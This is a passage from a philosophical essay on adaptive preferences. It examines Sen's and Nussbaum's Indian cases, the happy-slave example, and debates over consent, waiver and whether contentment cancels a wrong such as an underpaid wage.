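Sen (2002) later made a similar point about whole states in a *BMJ* editorial, *Health: perception versus observation*. He compared Kerala, where life expectancy was about 74, the highest in India, and nearly all the young could read, with Bihar, where lives were short and medical care was very poor. Kerala also had by far the highest rate of reported illness in India, even when people of the same age were compared, while Bihar had one of the lowest. Americans reported the same illnesses at higher rates than Keralans did. Taken at face value, these reports would imply that Bihar was the healthiest of the three places and the United States the least healthy.

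Sen's explanation was that people with more education and better medical care are better at recognising illness. Someone who grows up surrounded by disease, with few doctors, may think a preventable symptom is normal.

The charts in Sen's editorial combine life expectancy in the mid-1990s with illness reports from the mid-1970s for India and the mid-1980s for the United States. This mismatch probably doesn't matter much for the comparison within India, because *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan and colleagues, 2017) found that reported illness stayed well above the national average in Kerala and far below it in Bihar. The large national surveys it lists run from 1973–74 to 2014.

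A more serious difficulty is that some of the extra illness in Kerala may be real. Good doctors keep sick people alive, so people who would have died in Bihar may be living with a chronic disease in Kerala. To separate actual illness from reported illness, researchers have to examine the same people they question. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared Indians' reports of hypertension and lung disease with diagnostic tests and found that the reports substantially understated both. Chen and Mahal (2010), in *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, used a survey that asked older people to rate their overall health and also recorded their disabilities and illnesses. They found that the region where women lived generally affected how they perceived their health.

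If Sen is right about why reports differ, disadvantaged people within India should also report less illness than richer or better educated people, but the evidence conflicts. Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009), in *Are Self-Reports of Health and Morbidities in Developing Countries Misleading?*, tested this and found that the least educated people reported the most illness. But *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* cites Indian surveys in which wealthier people reported more illness than poorer people, although poorer people die younger.

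People's ratings of their own health also have some value. *Horizontal inequity in self-reported morbidity and untreated morbidity in India* cites a 1997 review by Idler and Benyamini, who found that in most studies these ratings improved predictions of who would die. People seem fairly good at judging their overall health but poor at telling whether they have a particular disease, especially one like hypertension that often has no symptoms.

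Sen's explanation for Kerala and Bihar is also about ignorance rather than resignation. A man in Bihar who thinks a chronic cough is normal has a false belief, but he may still want to be healthy, and he might want treatment at once if a doctor told him the cough was treatable. The comparison supports Sen's claim that reports from deprived people can be misleading, but it gives much less support to the idea that these people have stopped wanting what they lack.

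### Vasanti, Jayamma and the women of Andhra Pradesh

Nussbaum's evidence comes from women she met in India and bears more directly on what people want. Vasanti stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot and something a dependent wife had to put up with. She eventually left, and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police.

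Jayamma worked at a brick kiln where the women did heavier work than the men for less pay and had no chance of promotion. At home she did all the housework and supported the children from her earnings, while her husband spent his on himself. She didn't protest any of this. According to Nussbaum, she knew that things were this way and would stay this way, and it didn't strike her as wrong.

Nussbaum also talked to women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme arrived to raise their awareness, they apparently felt no anger about this and didn't think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they were much more discontented. They demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government, and they washed more often and kept flies off their food. When Nussbaum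 asked what had changed most, they answered almost in chorus, "We are cleaner now."

Nussbaum describes two stages of awareness that these women had to go through: seeing that their situation was bad, and seeing themselves as citizens with a right to something better. Vasanti had always understood that her situation was bad, but for years she didn't think of her husband as violating her rights. Jayamma and the women in Andhra Pradesh had not reached either stage.

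A survey interviewer who asked Vasanti about her marriage could have learned that she was unhappy in it, so her adaptation needn't have hidden her suffering. But she lacked the idea that she had a claim against anyone, and satisfaction questions don't cover that. In Andhra Pradesh, an official who judged the programme by how discontented people were would have had to call it a failure, just as the women were starting to look after their health and make demands on their government.

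But the same women were happy with the improvements, and Nussbaum says they wouldn't choose to go back to their old way of living. This is better evidence than their discontent alone, because they had experienced both ways of life. Still, Nussbaum met them after the programme, so the account of how they felt earlier depends on memory, and people who have just been through a government course on hygiene may know what answer a visitor expects. Jayamma's case is even less clear, because someone who doesn't waste energy on things she can't change may be sensible rather than have adapted her values.

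### Between subjective welfarism and platonism

Nussbaum rejects two extreme views of how a government should treat the fact that Jayamma accepts her wage. One, which she calls subjective welfarism, holds that all existing preferences count equally for political purposes and that society should base its choices on some total of them. This view is attractive because it respects people as they are. But it would leave Jayamma with her unjust wage because she has accepted it, and it would imply that women who don't ask for clean water don't need any.

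Nussbaum calls the other extreme platonism, though she doubts that Plato held it. Platonists think that what people want has no bearing on what is good or just. They can easily condemn Jayamma's wage, but they have no reason to care what she thinks of it, or to care that the women in Andhra Pradesh prefer their new way of life.

Many welfarists have tried to escape the first of these positions by correcting people's preferences. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a process he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which someone reflects repeatedly on the available facts, without pressure from authority, rewards, punishments or evaluative language. He called a desire rational if it would survive this process and irrational if it wouldn't. He hoped to make this distinction without bringing in outside values.

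Nussbaum argues that Brandt brings in value judgments anyway. His examples include a rich man who grew up fatherless during the Depression and now eats stale bread and buys second-hand clothes to save for his old age. Brandt says that early deprivation has exaggerated the man's desire for money. Nussbaum asks how anyone could tell that a desire is exaggerated without some idea of how much money ought to matter. Brandt also thinks his therapy would remove aversions that people have merely picked up from their culture, such as disdain for garbage collectors. Nussbaum replies that it might also remove their love of free speech and their aversion to cruelty, since people learn those from their culture too.

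Jayamma's case raises a further problem for Brandt. She already knew that the men earned more for lighter work. If she lacked the idea that this was unjust, more facts about wages might not have changed her mind, and Brandt's rules would forbid the therapist to tell her that it was unjust.

Nussbaum starts with a list of central capabilities, which she defends by philosophical argument. She then checks the list against what people want when they are well informed and free from intimidation, and expects the two largely to agree. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon had argued that desires matter here only because satisfying them is pleasant or because they point to things that are valuable on other grounds. Nussbaum thinks they also matter because politics should come from people and what matters to them. She also wants governments to secure capabilities but leave people free not to use them, which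 is part of her answer to the charge of paternalism.

### Khader's definition

The philosopher Serene Khader proposed a definition in 2011 that, unlike Elster's model of the fox, doesn't require the person to have given up an earlier desire. As LibreTexts reports it, a preference is adaptive if it meets three conditions:

1. It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
2. She formed it under conditions that were bad for her basic flourishing.
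3. We don't think anyone would have formed it under conditions that were good for it.

The girl who never wanted to go to school probably meets all three, assuming that basic flourishing includes some education. Giving up a childhood wish to sing opera, as Nussbaum did, doesn't count, because people can flourish without singing opera. A woman who grew up in comfort and fasts for religious reasons may be harming her health, but her preference isn't adaptive by this definition because she didn't form it under bad conditions.

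Khader's definition is narrower than the one used here and excludes most of the harmless cases, but applying it requires a good deal of judgement. Nobody can observe what Jayamma would have wanted if she had grown up under better conditions, and Khader's third condition depends on what "we" think about it. Khader deliberately leaves flourishing vague and confines it to basic matters, on which she thinks different cultures are more likely to agree. She also recommends that development workers treat their diagnosis as a suspicion, find out from the people concerned how the preference affects their lives and, if it still seems adaptive, look with them for a way to change things.

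### Who writes the list

Sen, Nussbaum and Khader all need some account of which goods matter, and Nussbaum provides hers openly. She says that Sen has never been willing to endorse a definite list but relies on one in practice, since he worries about women who don't expect enough to eat and not about short men who give up on basketball.

The agreement Nussbaum expects between her list and people's informed desires may be less impressive than it looks. She counts desires as informed only if they are formed under suitable conditions, such as equality and freedom from fear. These conditions already reflect much of the list, so people who live under them could be expected to want what is on it. Nussbaum accepts that any procedure she would find acceptable has values like these built into it. The women in Andhra Pradesh are a better check because they formed their view of the programme by living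 through it, not in a philosopher's ideal conditions. But they can vouch only for things like clean water, and a list of central capabilities contains much more.

Letting people choose the list themselves would bring the original problem back, even though it seems more democratic. LibreTexts points out that a group with low aspirations may leave off capabilities it assumes are out of reach. Adaptation can also affect what people do with the capabilities they have. Tania Burchardt studied people born in Britain in 1970 and found that, among sixteen-year-olds who had the opportunity to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced who took it. An official who checked only whether the opportunity existed would have missed this influence. Burchardt considered this systematic link between disadvantage and choice an injustice in itself.

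### A bad measure of welfare or a bad guide to policy

Even if everyone agreed on the list, someone could still hold that a contented person is well off and that governments should nevertheless give her clean water and fair wages. Nussbaum finds implausible a more modest version of this view, that satisfaction scores are a fine way to compare quality of life across countries as long as nobody bases constitutional principles on them. If people's preferences are a bad basis for political principles because fear, habit and low expectations have shaped them, they are also a bad measure of how people are doing, for the same reasons.

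A hedonist could resist this by holding that Sen's satisfied but exploited man really is well off if he feels good. When Sen asks whether we can possibly believe this, he is appealing to intuition, and the hedonist can answer that he does believe it. The hedonist could still oppose letting governments aim at satisfaction, because they would be tempted to raise it by lowering people's hopes. Adaptation would then give him a reason to distrust officials without changing his view of welfare.

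The evidence from Kerala and Bihar can't settle this disagreement, because there is no measure of welfare that both Sen and a hedonist would accept. Sen accepted that people have the last word on their own pain, because someone who feels no pain isn't in pain, whatever an observer thinks. They don't have the last word on whether they have hypertension, which a doctor can check with a cuff. A contented person who reports her feelings accurately can still be wrong about how she is doing if welfare is more like blood pressure, but not if it is like pain.

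Sen's argument is stronger against people who use satisfaction as evidence of something else, such as health, nutrition or fair treatment. A hedonist has no reason to object to the argument in this form. He can agree that contented villagers may have filthy water, and that someone should test it before deciding that they don't need a pipe.

Testing the water wouldn't reveal everything, though. Suppose the underpaid worker's wage of 60 gives her enough food, good health care and a respected place in her community. Her employer still owes her another 40, but she may have nearly every capability on a reasonable list. She also may not have an adaptive preference by Khader's definition, because accepting the wage is consistent with her basic flourishing.

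## The view that a victim's contentment does not cancel a wrong

Some philosophers would start from the 40 that the underpaid worker's employer still owes her, without considering her welfare. They often use a more extreme example, the happy slave.

An enslaved woman might have a kind master, eat well, like her work and have no wish to leave. (This case is invented and isn't evidence about real slaves, whose owners had every reason to describe them as content.) Even if she is as happy as any free woman, her health is excellent and her desires are her own in every sense, her master still takes the proceeds of her work and could sell her tomorrow. Her feelings don't change what he has taken or what he could do to her. So one can hold that she has a claim to her freedom and her wages without holding that they would make her happier.

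### Doors and door-keepers

Isaiah Berlin objected to the view that people are free as long as they can do what they want. Suppose a woman wants to go through door B, but someone has locked it and only door A is open. On this view, conditioning her to want door A instead would make her free, even though door B was still locked. Berlin found this absurd and concluded that her freedom also depends on doors she has no wish to use. Elster replied that people's wants should still count, provided they are autonomous.

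The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks Berlin should have gone further. Suppose a woman finds both doors open, but a door-keeper can shut door B whenever he likes and leaves it open only because he is fond of her. If she is free, then a woman with a hostile door-keeper could free herself by flattering him until he liked her. Pettit finds it as absurd to become free through flattery as by no longer wanting door B. He concludes that she is free only if there is no such door-keeper. This is the republican view of freedom, on which having a master makes someone unfree even if he never interferes.

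Pettit's argument from flattery seems a little weaker than Berlin's argument from adaptation. When a woman stops wanting to go through a locked door, only her wants have changed. When she charms the door-keeper into opening it, one could say that she has gained some freedom but can't rely on it. Still, both arguments are needed to explain why a happy slave is unfree. Berlin's is enough if her master would stop her from leaving, but only Pettit's applies if he would let her go as soon as she asked. Neither explains why she should have a complaint about lacking a freedom she doesn't want.

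### Women who make no complaint

In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), Mill answered people who defended men's rule over women by saying that women accepted it without complaint. He pointed out that thousands of women had petitioned Parliament for the vote, and others were demanding education and entry to the professions. Nobody could know how many more shared these wishes but had been taught that they were improper. A wife who complained of a violent husband risked more violence, because the law put her back in his power afterwards. Mill also thought that people under a long-established power begin by complaining about how their rulers use it, not about the power itself. When Simon de Montfort first summoned the commons to Parliament, they wanted relief from arbitrary taxes and from the king's officers, but none of them thought of dismissing ministers.

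These replies show that women were less content than they looked. Mill also gave a reply that would apply even if they were perfectly content, which was that men had used education to make each woman "not a forced slave but a willing one". He asked his readers to imagine that every young serf had grown up hoping above all to win the affection of some lord. Nearly everyone would then have believed that serfs and lords differed by nature, as they believed women and men did. He was willing to accept the judgment of custom and general feeling unless he could show "that my judge has been tampered with". If men have shaped women's opinion of men's power, they can't cite that opinion to defend the power. This doesn't prove that the power is wrong, and Mill argued for that separately.

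In *Servility and self-respect* (1973), the philosopher Thomas Hill described a wife who has absorbed such an upbringing completely. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants, and moves to a new city for his career without giving much weight to her own friendships. She has few interests of her own and thinks they matter less than his. Hill was puzzled by his reaction to such people, because their servility seems to be a moral defect, but nobody else seems to have a right to complain if they sacrifice only their own interests. He suggested that a servile person either doesn't know that she has the same basic rights as everyone else, or knows it and values them too little. On this account, a wife could do all the same things without being servile if she understood that she was her husband's equal and could stop.

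Even if the deferential wife is at fault for her servility, that doesn't excuse her husband. *The Deferential Wife Revisited* (2010) rejects two arguments for absolving such women of responsibility for their servility, but this concerns only the women's responsibility. Similarly, a man may be careless to leave his front door unlocked, but that doesn't excuse someone who steals his television.

Whether victims ought to protest is also a separate question. *Self-Respect and Protest* (Boxill, 1976) describes how two Black American leaders, Booker T. Washington and W. E. B. Du Bois, disagreed about this. Washington thought it wasn't self-respecting to keep protesting wrongs one could take no decisive steps to end, and Du Bois disagreed. Washington could advise people to keep quiet about a wrong without thinking their silence would make it right.

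### The wrong, the loss and the resentment

The wrong to the worker is that her employer keeps money he owes her. The loss is whatever she goes without as a result, and the resentment is her anger at how he treats her. These usually occur together, but they needn't. A landlord who lets himself into a tenant's flat, looks round and leaves has wronged her, though she may have lost nothing, and a man may resent a fair decision.

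A wrong can also cause a loss that the victim doesn't resent. Nussbaum quotes Rabindranath Tagore's story "Letter from a Wife", in which a doctor is upset by the unsanitary women's quarters and assumes that living there is constantly painful. The narrator writes that he was mistaken, because neglect "does not seem unjust" to people with a low opinion of themselves and so doesn't hurt them. By the time she writes the letter, however, she can call the neglect an injustice.

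Suppose the worker has been short 40 a week for 50 weeks, so that her employer owes her 2,000.

| What happens | The wrong | The loss | The resentment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer starts paying 100 a week | Stops, but the past wrong stands | Stops growing at 2,000 | May ease |
| Employer pays the 2,000 | He settles the debt without admitting it | He makes good the money | May ease |
| Employer admits the money was hers | He acknowledges it | Still 2,000 | May ease |
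| Worker becomes content | Continues | Grows by 40 a week | Disappears |

A hedonist would count the worker's distress as part of her loss and say that contentment reduces that loss. But her contentment doesn't reduce what the employer owes her. Redress involves the first three rows together, and each requires the employer to do something, whereas in the last row he has done nothing.

### Consent, waiver and forgiveness

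The most serious difficulty for this view is that victims can change what others owe them. A boxer who agrees to a fight can't complain when his opponent hits him. A creditor can cancel a debt, and people forgive friends who have let them down. Enoch quotes the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd's remark that consent turns "a trespass into a dinner party". If a moment's decision can change what someone is owed, it seems odd that years of sincere contentment can't. Anyone who insists on the worker's behalf that she still has a claim seems to be contradicting her own considered opinion.

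Part of the reason contentment does not cancel a wrong is that it is a state people are in, while consent and waiver are things they do. A landlord who doesn't care about the rent hasn't waived it, and one who badly wants it can still waive it. Forgiveness is different because it presupposes a wrong. Someone who forgives a thief gives up her resentment, but she can still ask for her money back.

But the contented worker may also tell her employer to keep her unpaid wages, just as a creditor cancels a debt. Whether this cancels the employer's debt to her may depend on what she knows.

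It is hard to see how someone could waive a claim she doesn't know she has. Suppose a man asks his sister for some boxes in their late mother's attic, and she tells him to take them. Neither knows that one box contains jewellery their mother left to the sister. Her permission to take the boxes doesn't make the jewellery his. Similarly, Jayamma didn't think of herself as having rights that her employer could violate, so her silence about her wage waived nothing. The same goes for a deferential wife who doesn't know that she is her husband's equal.

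In *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, Taylor denies that ignorance or false belief makes a person's decisions less autonomous, and so rejects a common argument for informing patients about the risks of treatment. If he is right, one can't dismiss Jayamma's acceptance of her wage by saying that ignorance made it less her own. But the point about waiver doesn't depend on autonomy. The sister's decision about the boxes may have been entirely autonomous, but it wasn't a decision about the jewellery.

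A bigger problem is that many people know what others owe them and have stopped caring. The worker may know that her wage should be 100, and a servile person may know that she has equal rights but care little about them. If either tells the wrongdoer not to worry about it, one can't object that she didn't know what she was giving up.

### Consent that injustice has shaped

Enoch can answer some of these cases, since he thinks consent is weaker when injustice has shaped the preferences behind it. He argues that consent has moral force mainly because people need it to direct their own lives, and consent shaped by injustice doesn't serve that purpose. He imagines a teenager who at first wants most to be a composer but comes to prefer philosophy. If she changed her mind because she lacked the talent, and then lets someone take her musical instruments, he isn't stealing them. If she changed her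 mind because she was lied to about her prospects, her permission may not fully justify him in taking them, even if someone else told the lie.

Enoch thinks an injustice makes a preference less autonomous only if the two are connected in the right way. Suppose a kidnapper holds a man for years in a room with a piano, and the man still loves playing the piano after his release. Enoch doesn't think this love is suspect, because it has little to do with the injustice of the kidnapping. He admits that he can't state exactly what the right connection is. He also treats autonomy as a matter of degree. The worse the injustice and the larger its part in shaping a preference, the less autonomous the preference is.

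In 1859 Mill wrote that the state shouldn't forcibly suppress Mormon polygamy, because the women entered it voluntarily. Enoch criticises Mill for not asking how the women came to be willing, but doesn't claim that the state should have intervened. The women may not have adapted their preferences at all. A woman may become a man's third wife because it is the best option her community leaves her. She has then consented to this marriage rather than to staying single, but she hasn't consented to having such poor options. Likewise, a worker who takes a job at 60 because everyone else pays 50 has agreed to 60 rather than 50, but not to 60 rather than 100.

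Enoch thinks that if a woman's consent isn't fully autonomous, this weakens one reason not to interfere in her marriage but doesn't give anyone a reason to interfere. Interventions often fail, outsiders may misjudge her situation, and she still has an interest in having the last word about her own life, which Enoch calls sovereignty. He also thinks a person can make such a preference her own, perhaps by understanding how injustice produced it and endorsing it anyway. So a victim may eventually be able to let a wrongdoer off, but not merely by getting used to what he did.

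Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, offers a counterexample. A gay man in a violently homophobic society prides himself on solving his own problems. He can't stop the attacks and police intimidation alone, so he reluctantly joins a group of activists. In time, working with them becomes one of the things that give his life meaning, and he would choose it even if he could now succeed alone. Oppression produced this preference, but Pettigrew hesitates to call the man's choices nonautonomous.

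Pettigrew also thinks Enoch's account may be circular. He imagines a society that offers women caring roles and men self-interested ones, and leads each group to want the roles it is offered. Nobody's preferences are extreme, and the society satisfies all of them. Whether it is oppressive seems to depend partly on whether the women's preferences are adaptive in the bad way. But on Enoch's account, that depends on whether the society is oppressive. Pettigrew worries that there may be no fact of the matter.

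This circle seems to arise only if injustice depends partly on which preferences a society satisfies. Someone who thinks women have a claim to enter any occupation can ask whether anyone stops them, without first deciding how to judge their preferences. Enoch himself says that one can't define the injustice by the damage to autonomy that it is supposed to explain.

Pettigrew returned to the subject in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), suggesting that the way unjust pressure shapes a preference matters. Suppose a man's family punished him whenever he wanted something for himself. He grew up sincerely wanting others to have what they want, and now offers a visitor an ornament she has admired. Pettigrew thinks it would still be wrong for her to take it, though perhaps less wrong than if he hadn't offered. He has similar doubts about a patient who agrees to dangerous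 surgery because his society has taught him that a life without work is worthless.

Pettigrew contrasts these two with Holt, who has never wanted children but has one because a partner and an unjust society punish childlessness. Looking after the child makes Holt pay attention to it, and Holt comes to see games that once seemed dull as part of forming a bond. Pettigrew thinks that if Holt later agrees to have another child, this consent is fully effective. Holt could make up their own mind, whereas the family's punishments left the generous man little room to decide what to want, and the patient had few other ideas to draw on.

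Holt's change of heart can justify having the second child, but not the bullying that led to the first. Holt may be delighted with the outcome, and may forgive the partner or even be grateful, but it can still be true that nobody had any right to apply the pressure.

### If nobody minds

A welfarist may still ask who has a complaint if neither the slave nor anyone else minds her enslavement. Having a complaint can mean either complaining or having grounds to complain. Nobody is complaining, but the slave may still have grounds to. The welfarist will then ask what those grounds could be if she is as happy as anyone.

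Sen and Williams objected that a utilitarian who knows an action's total effect on welfare does not need to know who is doing what to whom. Suppose a master gains 10 units of satisfaction from owning a slave, and she loses 30. The total is −20, so a utilitarian would free her. If she stops minding, her loss falls to 0 and the total rises to +10, so the utilitarian no longer has a reason to free her, even though the master gains no more than before.

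One possible compromise is that a thing matters only if somebody desires it, but the strength of the desire doesn't determine how much it matters. Sen and Williams pointed out that a thing's importance would then drop suddenly when the desire for it disappeared. The slave's freedom could matter enormously while she had the faintest wish for it, and not at all once the wish had gone. They suggested that freedom, like a fair deal, can be valuable even to someone who doesn't desire it, since they may lack the courage to desire it under a severely oppressive regime.

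Another reply is that a wrongdoer shouldn't gain from the effects of his own wrong. If contentment cancelled debts, an employer could underpay a worker until she gave up hope, and then keep the money because she had given up. This principle is a good reason not to let him cite her contentment in his defence. But it doesn't explain why he owed her the money, and it doesn't apply if he had no part in making her content, for example if she became content through religion.

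A utilitarian could support a strict rule against slavery because few masters are kind and a system that relied on their kindness would cause great misery. That seems right, but the objection to the happy slave's treatment then depends on what would happen to other people. The case itself doesn't force a determined welfarist to change his mind. He can accept that the objection depends on other people, or say that nothing has gone wrong in this one imaginary case.

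### Measuring freedom by preferences

If a slave's satisfaction doesn't show how free she is, freedom must be measured another way. Counting options would rate a choice of ten brands of soap above a choice of two careers. One alternative is to rank sets of options by people's preferences, but those preferences may themselves have adapted to people's circumstances.

Suppose the law lets women become nurses but not doctors, and a measure of freedom ranks sets of options by the option a woman likes best in each. By this measure, a woman who would rather be a doctor would be freer if both jobs were open to her. If she comes to prefer nursing, the measure implies that the law does not reduce her freedom. It may even imply that she has become freer, because her only option is now the one she likes best. Some theorists have therefore proposed using reasonable preferences instead of actual ones,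 but then somebody has to decide which preferences are reasonable.

Costella (2023), in *Adaptive Preferences, Self-expression and Preference-based Freedom Rankings*, argues that preference-based rankings don't need this remedy because people's all-things-considered preferences still contain information about whether having an option available contributes to their self-expression. The woman might prefer nursing, for example, but also prefer to choose it when she could also choose medicine, because becoming a nurse would then express something about her. A ranking that used this information could count the ban as a loss of freedom.

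Costella's proposal seems promising for people who have given up on a particular option but still value having a choice. It is less clear how the proposal would apply to the happy slave if she has come to think that choosing isn't for people like her, because more options might then add nothing to her self-expression as she sees it. Berlin and Pettit avoid this problem because they look at which options are closed to her and who has the power to close them, not at what she prefers.

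### Which claims come first

Someone who accepts that contentment does not cancel people's claims still has to decide what those claims are. The example of the happy slave is persuasive partly because hardly anyone now doubts that she has a claim to be free. Enoch acknowledges that there is no such agreement about whether raising girls in a polygamous community wrongs them.

Claims can also compete. Suppose a labour inspector has time for only one case, and must choose between a contented worker who is underpaid by 40 a week and a miserable one who is underpaid by 30. She can't decide just by knowing that both claims are valid. Nor would it help to treat claims as limits that no gain in satisfaction can override, since she can't enforce both. She might reasonably help the miserable worker first, without thinking that the contented worker is owed any less.

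It is also unclear who may press a claim that its owner doesn't care about. The claim belongs to the contented worker, and she may not want an inspector to act for her, so the inspector has some reason to ask her first. She might take the money and decline the apology, or give up both, this time knowing what she was giving up.

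## The view that adapted contentment is a real gain

La Fontaine ended his fable by asking whether the fox didn't do better to scorn the grapes than to complain. Complaining wouldn't have brought the grapes within reach, and it would have left him miserable as well as hungry. Some philosophers think people who resign themselves to an injustice can gain in the same way. They claim that the underpaid worker is better off content on 60 than furious on 60, and that her contentment is worth as much as anybody else's. They can still accept that her employer owes her another 40.

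### Advice from the Stoics and the Epicureans

Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, draws the case for adaptation from the Stoics and the Epicureans. Both thought that happiness depends on getting what one wants, and concluded that it is unwise to want things one probably can't have. (Buddhists also blame suffering on craving, but they recommend loosening it even for things within reach.) Breakey calls it "Hellenistic adaptation" when someone loses a desire because, in her circumstances, it was getting in the way of her happiness. She may do this on purpose, as in Elster's character planning, or without intending to, as when she gradually gets over a former lover. Breakey excludes the fox in the sour grapes fable because he changed his opinion of the grapes without evidence, when he could simply have stopped wanting them.

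According to Breakey, wanting the unattainable makes people unhappy in four ways. They are disappointed when they fail, and anxious beforehand because they can't control the outcome. Some wants are unpleasant to have, like an itch. And pursuing them takes time and effort that people need for other things. The worker who still wants her 40 probably suffers all of these. She is disappointed every payday, worries that she will lose her job if she asks again, and spends her evenings writing letters to her employer. If no letter will ever work, she has good reason to stop wanting it.

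But she could be wrong about that, and Breakey accepts that adaptation can rest on a mistake. He cites the Stoic Epictetus, who described fourteen-year-old girls noticing that men valued them only for pleasure and placing their hopes in adorning themselves. On Breakey's reading, the girls adapted to what looked like their best chance of happiness without knowing what other chances they had or how briefly this one would last.

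Epictetus also thought that adaptation makes people free. Anyone who can give or withhold what a person wants is that person's master, so a person who wants nothing that depends on others has no master. He is partly right. Once the worker stops caring about the 40, her employer can't upset her by keeping it or win her gratitude by handing over a little of it, so she has more control over her mood. But she has no more control over her wages. Like Pettit's door-keeper, her employer keeps his power. He can still dismiss her, and he still has the money.

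Breakey's defence is also limited to people whose preferences have adapted. Nussbaum's Vasanti hated her husband's violence but put up with it, so Breakey thinks her preferences never adapted. He describes her state as learned helplessness, a belief drawn from experience that nothing she does will help, combined with learned worthlessness, a belief that her wishes don't matter. People in this state aren't happy. So if the worker still wants the money and has merely concluded that nobody cares what she wants, she has not become content. Breakey suggests that studying where people stop adapting and become helpless might show which goods are needs and which are only wants.

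### Reasons the worker would stand by

People can have good reasons to act on a preference even if it came from mistreatment. Breakey imagines a woman called Amy whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her talent. Amy is now free of them and loves the game. Forbidding her to play would harm her, and saying so doesn't excuse her parents.

Colburn would ask whether the influence on her had been covert. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replied that Colburn hadn't shown that anything is wrong with preferences formed under covert influence. Bruckner's own test, which Breakey adopts, is whether the person would now endorse the preference after examining it. If she would, it is rational and gives her a genuine reason to act, however she came by it. Breakey adds that nearly everyone wants to be happy, so people will usually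 endorse an adaptation that has made them happier, provided they were right about their circumstances.

The worker may have two preferences that need separate tests. She may prefer a quiet life to a long fight over 40, which gives her a reason to skip the union meeting, and she could easily endorse that preference. She would have more trouble endorsing a preference for a wage of 60 over one of 100, if she has one, because the extra money would do her no harm. Her employer can say that she has the wage she prefers only if she prefers 60 to 100, but her contentment is evidence only that she prefers a quiet life to a long fight.

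Whether she passes the test also depends on how demanding the reflection has to be. She will probably endorse her adapted preferences if she may rely on everything she came to believe while she was giving up hope, but nobody could pass if it required knowing what every other life open to them would have been like. Hill's deferential wife would presumably endorse her deference after any ordinary amount of reflection. Under Bruckner's test, she would then have reasons to go on deferring. That may be acceptable as long as nobody treats them as reasons for her husband to expect her deference.

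Similarly, Breakey thinks adapted preferences deserve respect when the question is what a person consents to, but not when a government is deciding how to distribute opportunities among other people. Suppose a woman facing hostile employers decides she would rather not have a career. This may be a sensible and autonomous decision for her, but it is no reason to think her daughters should make the same one. By the same argument, the worker's contentment is no reason to offer the next recruit 60, and it is only a weak reason to keep paying the worker herself 60. She stopped wanting 100 because she couldn't get it, and that reason no longer applies once an inspector enforces the full wage.

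Breakey also uses adaptation to explain why governments should respect people's expectations, a point he takes from Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism. People let their wants grow to match what they can count on, so a government that suddenly redistributes property frustrates wants that were reasonable to form. This may be why even a just redistribution makes people uneasy. But if the law has let the employer keep the 40 for years, he has come to rely on it, and the worker has learned to do without it. Paying her in full will disappoint him, and she may not have been hoping for it. An argument that gives weight to what people are used to will therefore tend to favour those who already have the money.

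### What the worker would still choose

In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, Baber (2017) defends the view that people are better off the more highly they rank what they get. She thinks critics like Nussbaum confuse preferences with cravings. She defines a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another given all the relevant information, which someone can have without longing. Baber, a dieter, has trained herself to walk past the cheese counter without craving any. She would still eat the cheese if it weren't fattening, so she still prefers it to tofu.

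She draws up rankings for the fox and for Jayamma, the brick-kiln worker. The underpaid worker's ranking would have the same form:

1. 100 a week, with no frustration
2. 60 a week, with no frustration
3. 60 a week, with frustration

When the worker resigns herself to her wage, she moves from third place to second, which is a real improvement. Full pay would move her to first. Baber calls the first kind of change life-adjustment and the second life-improvement. Her theory explains why life-improvement is better, other things being equal, without relying on a list of central capabilities or supposing that anything has gone wrong with the worker's mind. The worker is doing as well as she can with her options, but she should have better ones.

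Baber's account also covers people who gave up no desire because they never had one. A student who picks Spanish may prefer Sanskrit without having heard of it, if she would choose it once she knew about it. In the same sense, the girl who grew up where no girl went to school could prefer to go.

Baber's evidence is that the women in Nussbaum's stories took better options when these appeared. Vasanti left her husband once she learned that her family would take her back. The villagers in Andhra Pradesh demanded clean water when they learned that they might get it. Baber contrasts these women with the bank employees held hostage in Stockholm in 1973, who rejected the government's help and defended their captors even after being freed. She argues that the hostages' preferences had really changed, and that such changes are rare.

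Baber thinks the women in Andhra Pradesh had preferred clean water all along and had only lacked information, whereas Nussbaum thinks the programme challenged what they wanted. It is hard to know whether Baber is right, because a woman who demands a tap after the programme behaves the same way whether she already wanted one or came to want one through it. Baber's reading is very plausible for water, since nobody enjoys dirty water, but less so for political equality.

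The same doubt applies to some survey figures Baber discusses. In 2003, 44% of Nigerian women said a husband could be justified in beating his wife, compared with 21% in 2013. Baber suggests that many of the women who said yes were reporting the local rules, not their own preferences, and that education teaches people that other places have other rules. A worker who tells an interviewer that 60 is the right wage for a woman may likewise be reporting the going rate. But the Nigerian figure would also have fallen if women had changed their minds about what was right.

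Some subjectivists replace adapted desires with the desires a person would have in ideal conditions. This invites Nussbaum's objection to Brandt, that whoever chooses the conditions can choose the answer. Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that the replacement is a mistake anyway. On this view, a subjectivist can start from people's actual attitudes and still explain why their wellbeing shouldn't be limited to fulfilling their adapted desires.

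The wage example suggests one way this could work. The worker may have stopped wanting 100 a week, but she still wants a warmer coat, a dentist for her daughter and a Sunday off from her second job. Another 40 would pay for these, so it would make her better off by her own standards, and we don't have to imagine what an ideal version of her would want. This reasoning works for money because money has many uses. It works less well for a vote, which a woman may not want for any further purpose. It would also fail for a worker who had stopped wanting everything the higher wage could buy.

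### The same preference at eighteen and at forty

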